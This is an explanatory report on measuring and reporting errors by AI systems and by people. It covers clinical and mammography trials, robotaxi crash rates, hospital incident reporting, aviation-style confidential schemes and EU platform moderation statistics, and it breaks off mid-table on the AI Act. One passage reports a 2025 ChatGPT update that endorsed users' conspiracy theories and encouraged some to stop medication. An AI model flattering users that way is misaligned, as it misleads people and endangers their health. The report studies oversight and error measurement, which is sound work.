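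The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. If Zimmerman's patients tended to be sicker, the AI group would have had more failures even if the tool helped. The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, but neither figure establishes that the tool changed outcomes.

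Errors can fall without a detectable change in patient outcomes. Suppose that treatment fails for 1.3% of patients after a correct decision and for 2.6% after an error. If 57% of visits contain a treatment error, the overall failure rate is 0.57 × 2.6% + 0.43 × 1.3%, or about 2.04%. Reducing errors to 49% of visits lowers it to about 1.94%. That is one fewer failure per 1,000 patients, or about five in a group the size of the trial's, where chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14.

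The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Many errors also do no visible harm within two weeks. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance, and untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years. Patients may even be happier after an error. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whose medication a physician judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

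A less favorable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 encounters rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. But when the researchers looked at specific actions, they found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals for malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out an improvement, but they are a reason to be cautious about the expert ratings.

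### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

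The trial compares two whole systems. It can show which one misses more cancers, but it doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the radiologists'.

Women with a normal result don't go for a biopsy, so a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calls their frequency a central measure of how well screening works. The count also has the advantage of not depending on the judgement of the people who read the original mammograms.

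The raw numbers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The share in the last row is recall, which medical papers call sensitivity. The difference in recall was statistically significant. Both systems correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher recall did not come with more false alarms.

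The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's statement that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years is therefore too strong. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did, because the upper limit of 18% is below 20%. This result is useful because the system needs much less of the radiologists' time.

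Most of the improvement in recall comes from finding additional cancers that did not show up as interval cancers in the standard group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no reduction in interval cancers, recall in the AI group would have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the standard group probably had many similar cancers that went undetected. Some of the additional cancers found with AI would otherwise have been found at later screenings, so AI led to earlier detection. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

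Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of errors, because some tumours are invisible or don't yet exist at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They classed 17% as clear misses and found no sign of cancer in 41%. The rest had faint signs. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* describes a similar review of 476 British cases, in which 59% of the cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight, but only 5% looked suspicious. The share counted as human error therefore depends on how much a radiologist should be expected to notice without knowing where to look.

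ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers at the previous screening. If a quarter of the 93 cases in the standard group were avoidable, that is about 23 misses. Preventing half of these would leave about 82 interval cancers, the number in the AI group. A 12% fall could thus reflect a large reduction in avoidable misses, although it could also be due to chance.

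The trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes. It is too early to say whether using the system will reduce deaths from breast cancer.

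### Self-driving cars in the United States

A crash is easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis, but human drivers don't report all their crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The requirement covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control to a person at the last moment. The reports don't include the miles driven, which researchers need to calculate crash rates and usually get from the company.

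For human drivers, researchers typically take crashes from police records and miles from official traffic estimates. They have to count crashed vehicles and not just crashes, because a company's records include every crash that involves one of its cars. Suppose that people drive 500 million miles in a city and have 1,000 crashes, each between two cars. There are 2 crashes per million miles, but 4 crashed vehicles. Comparing the company's rate with 2 instead of 4 would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

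Unreported crashes can change the comparison even more. NHTSA has estimated that police receive no report of roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. For example, if police records show 4 damage-only crashes per million miles for human drivers and an automated fleet reports 8, including every scrape, the fleet's crash rate looks twice as high. But if the police records omit 60% of human crashes, the true human rate is 4 / 0.4 = 10, and the fleet's rate is 20% lower. Correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported raises a recorded rate of 2 to only about 2.9, so underreporting affects injury comparisons less.

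Road type matters because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and 4 times per million miles on city streets, and do 70% of their driving on motorways. They average 1.9 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives only in the city and crashes 3 times per million miles crashes more often than this average, but 25% less often than people on the same streets.

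Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with these problems in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. They matched the human crash rates to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployment or suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Unreported human crashes can't explain a gap of that size, because the reduction would still be about 94% if the human rate were cut by 32%.

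These results still call for caution because the researchers worked for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a careful, sober driver. Deaths are also too rare for 56.7 million miles to settle whether the cars prevent them. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

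### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison tests people and AI on the same cases, or on groups that differ only by chance. One set of cases in the Kenyan trial would not meet this standard. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of the AI's outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. This does not show that clinicians err 17 times as often as the AI, because the sample included only cases where the AI had objected to something in the clinician's notes. It left out every case where the clinician made a mistake and the AI noticed nothing. A random sample of all visits would have included the AI's misses too.

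Randomisation solves this problem when people and AI can't handle the same cases, as in the Swedish trial and the bail experiment in Wisconsin. Without it, researchers have to match the cases as well as they can, and the cases may still differ in ways they didn't measure.

Human and machine errors also have to be defined the same way. In the review of 1,469 Kenyan encounters, reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' first notes and harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the AI's responses. But the first notes were often unfinished, so a clinician may have had the right diagnosis in mind and not yet typed it, whereas the AI's response was complete. The AI also had the patient history and examination findings that the clinician had gathered. A fairer test would compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions of clinicians who had the same information and no AI.

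Finally, researchers need to look equally hard for both sides' errors. Suppose people and an AI each make 10 errors per 100 decisions. If researchers find 90% of the AI's errors and 40% of the people's, they will record 9 and 4, and the AI will appear to make more than twice as many errors. Rechecking only one side causes a similar problem. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the AI recommendations that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Researchers would need to re-examine the 137 first notes that reviewers had linked to severe or life-threatening risks in the same way before comparing the two totals.

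If researchers can't look equally hard for human and machine errors, they can compare only the errors that are hard to miss on either side. A driver may keep quiet about a dented bumper, but a crash that sets off an airbag is much more likely to be reported to the police. Such crashes are rarer, though, so measuring their rate with the same precision takes many more miles of driving.

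## Why do many errors go unreported?

Some errors go unreported because they leave no obvious trace. A wrong diagnosis, for example, may leave only an ordinary-looking note. Even the errors that somebody writes down rarely reach the people who are supposed to learn from them. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites evidence that official records omit more than 95% of the adverse events that appear in medical records. That figure is for medicine in general and excludes events that nobody wrote down.

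Errors have more chances to go unreported when AI is involved. In a hypothetical hospital, AI tools contribute to 1,000 errors in a year.

| Step | Share that gets through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | 40% | 400 |
| They realise that AI was involved | 50% | 200 |
| They report it | 20% | 40 |
| The report has enough detail to investigate | 50% | 20 |

If the hospital persuades twice as many staff to report what they know, it gets 40 usable reports instead of 20, but it still learns nothing about the 800 errors that nobody noticed or linked to AI. The real shares at each step are mostly unknown, though there is some evidence about each one.

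### Errors nobody notices

ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often AI goes wrong. Someone who saw one bad output counts the same as someone who saw 500. The survey probably also understates the problem, because safety leaders hear about many errors only if staff report them. Even so, more respondents were unsure than had knowingly encountered a wrong output.

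Some faults can't be seen in any single case. In the earlier example, the clinic had to follow up 400 moles to find out whether the model's 93% confidence was justified. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes another fault, in which a tool is so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors wouldn't think of that as a malfunction, so the manufacturer might never hear about it.

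Finding such faults requires someone to look for them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable.

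### Errors nobody links to AI

An Australian patient found a false claim in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. According to the AI Incident Database, the claim reportedly came from an AI scribe, which turns doctor-patient conversations into notes. She knew about the scribe because she had agreed to its use at the start of her appointment. A patient who didn't know about it would probably have blamed the doctor.

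Two US hospital groups have tried to record when AI is involved in safety problems. Healthcare Innovation reports that Duke Health, which oversees more than 100 algorithms, was introducing a flag in March 2026 that lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI. Staff can send other problems to a central inbox, and clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. MedStar Health has built a similar option into its reporting system. Raj Ratwani, the MedStar expert who described how physicians miss errors in AI-drafted messages, called it "a weak solution". Staff may attribute a problem to something other than AI. For example, a nurse who finds a wrong dose in a patient's notes will report a documentation error if she doesn't know that an AI scribe drafted the notes.

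MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals, which doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. A hospital could also set the flag automatically by matching each safety report with a log of the AI tools used for that patient. The flag would show only that AI was present, not that it caused the error. If a scribe drafts the notes for 80% of visits, about 80% of the incidents that have nothing to do with the scribe will carry the flag too. But if 95% of documentation errors carry it, those errors are (0.95/0.80) / (0.05/0.20), or almost five times, as common in visits with the scribe as in visits without it, which would be a good reason to investigate.

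Other organisations have no flag for AI-related events. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large health service, and its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) found no AI-specific way to report safety events related to AI-generated documentation (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). VA leaders compared the department's AI chatbots to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. In an earlier memo, VA OIG (2026) noted that the officials who introduced the chatbots for clinical use had not coordinated with the VA's patient-safety centre.

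### Fear of blame and surveillance

ECRI's annual list of the main patient safety concerns for 2026 ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth (Advisory Board, 2026). ECRI believes this culture discourages healthcare workers from reporting near misses and other concerns (HIT Consultant, 2026). This explanation is plausible, but an expert ranking doesn't measure how many reports fear prevents.

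AI may make the fear worse, because someone who reports an AI error often has to report her own as well. If a physician sends a patient an AI-drafted message that overlooks the signs of a blood clot, she can't report the draft without admitting that she approved it. If she corrects the draft before sending it, she can report the error without embarrassment. But she may not bother if the correction took ten seconds and the form takes ten minutes, so near misses may go unreported too.

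Staff may also worry that error records will be used to monitor them. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, describes a survey in which 65% of respondents reported behavioural tracking. The survey did not concern error records, but such records could easily add to the feeling of being watched. A hospital that logs every override, and how long each nurse took to make it, has a detailed record of nurses' work even if it keeps the log for another purpose. If managers start to question nurses who override the AI unusually often, the safest course for a nurse is to accept its advice, which increases the over-reliance that the log was meant to detect.

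### What the reporting form leaves out

The FDA keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. Many of these reports lacked basic facts, which were missing more often than in reports about medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
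| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts in the paper imply 65% for the second row instead of 73%, but that is still well above 43%.

The missing locations matter more for AI than for most devices because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another that treats different patients. An investigator who doesn't know where an error happened can't check for this. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get the missing information. In one case, the maker of a blood glucose monitor reported that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

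The form also sorts events only as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. Two of the 943 reports concerned deaths, and both indicated that the device was not to blame. One "injury" involved a patient whose heart analysis had wrongly come back negative. The manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly. Several "malfunctions" of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using expired test strips. Because the database does not track human error separately, someone who counts the reports will blame devices for mistakes that people made.

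Some of the most important AI faults don't fit the reporting form because they aren't single events with a date and a victim. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer model that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. Another model may get worse because a hospital's patients have changed since the manufacturer trained it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the model's performance. These updates would suit such faults better than individual reports, but they rely on manufacturers to look for problems in their own products.

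### What organisations keep to themselves

A hospital that learns of an AI error may have good reasons not to disclose it. Ratwani said that electronic health record vendors' contracts typically leave liability with the hospital, and that he sees something similar happening with AI. A hospital that publicises an error could then invite a lawsuit. The vendor could fix the fault for every customer but has less at stake.

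Listed companies have to tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether these companies' filings mention AI incidents. They matched 307 of the AI Incident Database's incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the US, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

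| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language often did not closely match the event. It covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check whether the search had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found none.

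The result doesn't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. Securities law generally requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrong decision that seriously harms someone may not affect the share price of Alphabet, which accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents. The incidents that did appear in filings mostly had legal consequences or large costs, such as about $304 million for the property company Zillow. All the incidents in the database were already public, because it relies on media coverage. The study therefore can't show how many incidents companies kept private, but it does show that filings for investors are a poor source of information about incidents.

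### When the safer hospital files more reports

Even if every report were complete, their number would say little about safety. It is the product of three things:

reports = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors reported

Consider two hospitals that use the same kind of AI.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 3% |
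| Errors | 600 | 300 |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Reports per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 3 |

Hospital A files twice as many reports although its error rate is a third of B's. Dividing by the exposure denominator corrects the impression.

But the correction works only because staff at both hospitals report the same share of errors. Suppose Hospital A makes reporting easier and its share rises to 40%. It now files 240 reports, or 4 per 1,000 decisions, and looks more dangerous than B even after the correction, though its care hasn't changed. To compare the hospitals fairly, someone has to audit a random sample of decisions at each. The audit also shows how many of the errors staff had already reported, and so whether low numbers reflect good care or underreporting.

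The same problem affects comparisons between products. A system that identifies microbes and the blood glucose monitor together account for 594 of the 943 reports about AI devices. Babic and colleagues caution that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. If regulators or journalists treat a high count as a sign of danger, they give diligent manufacturers a reason to report less.

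### Databases built from news stories

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database draw mostly on journalism, so an incident has to interest a reporter to be included. Suppose robotaxis kill 10 people in a year and a welfare model wrongly refuses 10,000 claims. If the press covers nine of the deaths and five of the refusals, a database will contain almost twice as many robotaxi incidents as welfare incidents.

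The database's front page in September 2026 illustrates what makes the news. Of the five incidents listed, two concerned police officers who used a licence-plate reader to track women, one a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and one an attacker who reportedly planned a stabbing with ChatGPT. Only the fifth, a false note about psychedelic mushrooms, resembled the ordinary errors of AI-assisted decisions. One of the police stories had appeared in October 2022, almost four years before its entry, so a count by date added would assign it to the wrong year.

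Researchers can correct for some gaps in reporting. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving car incidents between 2014 and 2025, which had generated 565 media reports. They adjusted for an average reporting delay of 170 days and divided by the miles driven in California, where companies must report both mileage and collisions. Even so, they concluded that such statistical models can't determine the risk by themselves, and they recommend that expert panels use the models to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control. Most AI systems have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a very rough guide to how many people commit fraud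 with it.

News-based databases are still useful for discovering what can go wrong, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database where US companies would report incidents themselves. This would reduce the dependence on journalists, but calculating incident rates would still require data on how much the systems were used.

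### Confidential reporting and limited immunity

Aviation has the best-known scheme for overcoming the fear of blame. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA's analysts can call the people who report to ask for missing details, then remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a database. An anonymous form would also protect people who report, but analysts could not call them to fill gaps like those common in reports about AI devices.

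The scheme also gives pilots a reason to report. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The FAA can still put the violation on record. The violation must be inadvertent, and the protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, a lack of competence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

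ECRI offers something similar for AI in healthcare, but without the immunity. It has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972, and recently extended it to AI errors, including those that staff catch in time. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which may encourage people who don't report because they expect nothing to happen. According to Health Data Management, ECRI has begun to receive reports about AI.

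Offering doctors immunity for reporting errors would be difficult. A pilot's main worry is the FAA, so the FAA's promise of immunity removes much of the risk. A doctor who approves a harmful AI recommendation may have to answer to her employer, a licensing board and the patient's lawyer, and none of them can promise immunity on behalf of the others.

### Just culture and accountability

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires a just culture in aviation, in which staff aren't punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. An employer may not penalise staff because of what a report reveals, unless it reveals wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. After consulting staff representatives, each organisation must write internal rules that explain how it will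 apply these principles.

When staff work with AI, it is hard to decide which of their mistakes are honest. One useful test is whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. Managers who know how the case ended judge this poorly, which is another reason to measure how often staff miss the model's errors.

The rule on staff consultation could also ease the fear of surveillance. NASA can keep a pilot's name from her employer, but a hospital owns the logs of its AI tools, so nurses have to trust the hospital not to misuse them. An agreement to keep individual logs out of appraisals would be easier to trust if staff helped write it and could complain to an outside body about breaches.

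Critics object that immunity weakens accountability, and a patient harmed by a careless doctor may reasonably want more than an anonymous entry in a database. But the objection is fairly weak for honest mistakes by individuals. If most errors come to light only because somebody reports them, punishing those who report mainly teaches others to keep quiet. Protecting the report also needn't protect anyone from other evidence. An injured patient can still obtain the medical notes and seek compensation, which the hospital can pay without disciplining the doctor.

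The objection to immunity is much stronger for companies. If a manufacturer could gain immunity by reporting that its model misses a certain kind of melanoma, it could file the report and keep selling the model. Pilots are usually endangered by their own errors, but a manufacturer may lose more by fixing a fault than by leaving it alone. Any protection for companies should therefore be narrower. It could, for example, cover only faults that a company reports promptly, and end if the company fails to fix them or to warn customers.

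### Reports from outside the organisation

Outsiders may report errors that people inside an organisation don't notice or don't want to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators of advanced AI models. A safe harbour protects people from legal action as long as they follow agreed rules. A researcher could then test a chatbot with hundreds of invented medical questions and publish its mistakes without fear that the developer will sue. Such testing doesn't depend on anyone reporting a real error, but researchers can test only systems they have access to, which usually rules out a tool built into a hospital's records system. They also tend to pick questions that are likely to expose faults, so the share of wrong answers overstates the error rate in ordinary use.

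The people affected by a system can sometimes see errors that its operators miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the complaints worked only because the problem was bad enough to spread on social media. They propose permanent channels through which people can report bad experiences with one system. Whoever runs the channel would look for patterns across the reports and act on them. News-based databases record single events from thousands of systems, so they rarely contain enough cases to reveal a pattern in any one system.

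One hypothetical example is a scribe that repeatedly makes errors in visits about pregnancy complications. Suppose these visits make up 8% of all visits but 30% of the complaints about the scribe. Their complaint rate is then about five times that of other visits ((0.30/0.08) / (0.70/0.92) ≈ 4.9). If patients report the same share of errors in both kinds of visit, that share cancels out, and the hospital can compare the error rates without knowing it. If pregnant patients read their notes more carefully than others and so report a larger share, the hospital would have to compare a sample of notes from each group to find out whether the scribe makes errors more often in the pregnancy visits.

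The method is harder to use when an outsider runs the reporting channel. In another example, an activist group collects reports from a bank's loan applicants to see whether the bank's algorithm discriminates. The group may learn that 200 Black applicants and 100 white applicants believe the bank wrongly refused them. But it can't tell whether the bank treated Black and white applicants differently without knowing how many of each applied and what their finances were, and only the bank has those figures.

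Dai and colleagues knew of no such reporting channel in mainstream use for AI, so there is little evidence about who would use one. People with little time, poor English or a fear of the authorities would probably report fewer errors, even though they may suffer more of them. People can also report only the decisions they know about, so a bank that wants reports from its applicants must first tell them that a model scored them.

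## What do current laws require to be reported?

Most current laws require either regular publication of error rates or notification of an authority after a serious event. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish error rates, while the EU's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York require companies to notify an authority. Published rates can cover thousands of small errors without explaining any of them, whereas a notification can explain one event in detail but is required only if the event is serious. Neither approach requires an organisation to count its staff's errors alongside those of its AI.

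### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube use automated tools to find and remove posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires them to publish indicators of how accurate these tools are and how often they may be wrong. Article 42(2)(c) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The breakdown is useful because an overall figure can hide poor performance in less widely used languages. If 95% of violations occur in widely used languages, and a tool catches 90% of those but only 30% of the rest, its overall recall is still 87%.

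At first, platforms reported in their own formats. Since July 2025, Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 has required them to report accuracy, precision and recall in common templates. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports in the new format, which eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025.

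Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, the highest possible, but a recall of 0.52. On these figures, its tools missed almost half of the posts they should have caught. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015, so its tools caught about 1 violation in 670.

A tool can have high accuracy and poor recall if violations are rare. If 10,800 of every 1,000,000 items on YouTube broke the rules, tools with a recall of 0.0015 would flag about 16 of them and miss the other 10,784. With YouTube's reported precision of 0.8635, they would also flag 2 or 3 harmless items. The total would be about 10,786 errors per million items, or an accuracy of 0.9892, as YouTube reported. As with the moles, a tool that never flagged anything would have about the same accuracy.

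Human reviewers and user reports may catch many of the rule-breaking videos that YouTube's tools miss, so the tools' low recall doesn't show that almost all such videos stay online. YouTube may also count violations in an unusual way. It reported a recall of 0.9996 for its ads, and Trujillo and colleagues think the large gap between the recall for ads and for videos raises questions about what the figures mean.

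### Why the figures are hard to compare

A platform's three figures also reveal how common violations were among the items it tested. Let *p* be the share of tested items that broke the rules, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. The tools miss a share *p*(1 − *R*) of all items and wrongly flag a share *pR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these errors equal 1 − accuracy, so

*p* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

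The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The calculation assumes that each platform based all three figures on the same items, and some results are rough because the platforms rounded their figures.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 1% or less |
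| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | Impossible |

TikTok probably tested its tools on videos it already had reason to suspect, since it is unlikely that 96% of everything people post there breaks its rules. If so, its recall leaves out every violation that nobody suspected. Facebook seems to have used something closer to a sample of ordinary posts, which is a much harder test. Its recall of 0.52, compared with TikTok's 0.938, may therefore reflect stricter measurement rather than worse moderation.

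The accuracy, precision and recall that Snapchat reported can't all describe the same decisions. Accuracy can't be lower than precision plus recall minus 1, which is 0.89 for Snapchat, but Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84. It may have calculated the three figures from different samples.

The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for 7. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes LinkedIn as reporting by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. A single figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, can't show whether a tool works badly in one of them.

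Some of these failures are easier to forgive than others, because measuring recall in every language is a lot of work. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 violations, so the margin of error for a recall of 0.52 is about 10 percentage points. Checking that many posts in each of 24 languages means checking 240,000 in total. Using the right language codes takes almost no effort, but TikTok failed to do so for seven languages in another part of its report.

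Outsiders can't easily check the figures either. Platforms also have to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and these eight submitted about 630 million in six months. But the records don't identify the posts, so nobody can look at a sample and judge whether the platform was right. The records also don't reliably show which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

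They recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks on each report before publication. These checks could catch wrong language codes and inconsistent figures like Snapchat's, but they couldn't show whether a platform had tested its tools on ordinary posts or on suspicious ones. The templates would also need a field for how each platform chose its sample.

### Human moderators' errors

The DSA's accuracy duty covers only automated moderation. In 2019, a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated judgements. Davy describes Facebook's reply as non-committal in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Facebook argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, even though it already used the measures internally. Ambiguous cases make error rates less certain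 for automated decisions as well as human ones.

Leaving out people's errors can make automation look better than it is. Suppose a platform must judge 1,000,000 posts, of which 100,000 are hard cases. Its tools get 1% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong, while its moderators would get 20% of the hard ones wrong.

| | Errors by tools | Errors by people | Published error rate | Actual error rate |
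|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools judge everything | 39,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| People judge the hard cases | 9,000 | 20,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Passing the hard cases to people is a good decision, but the published figure makes the improvement look almost three times as large as it is. It also doesn't show that people now make more than two thirds of the remaining errors.

Davy distinguishes evaluation metrics, which need someone to judge whether decisions were right, from operational metrics, such as the number of posts removed. Most of the metrics the DSA requires are operational. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more posts by mistake, but successful appeals give only a minimum count of wrongful removals. An audit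 of a few hundred randomly chosen removals would have given a much better estimate.

The metrics seem to have been chosen based more on existing practice than on what the public needs to know. When the European Commission consulted on the DSA in 2020, it asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily. Davy finds that the list in the consultation closely resembles the one in the final law. Because the list is part of the law itself, it is slow to change. Davy suggests pressing the largest platforms to include evaluation metrics in the yearly risk assessments that the DSA also requires, and using the DSA's provisions on data access for researchers.

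### Accuracy, logs and monitoring under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, as well as AI in many medical devices. Four of the duties concern errors.

| Duty | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
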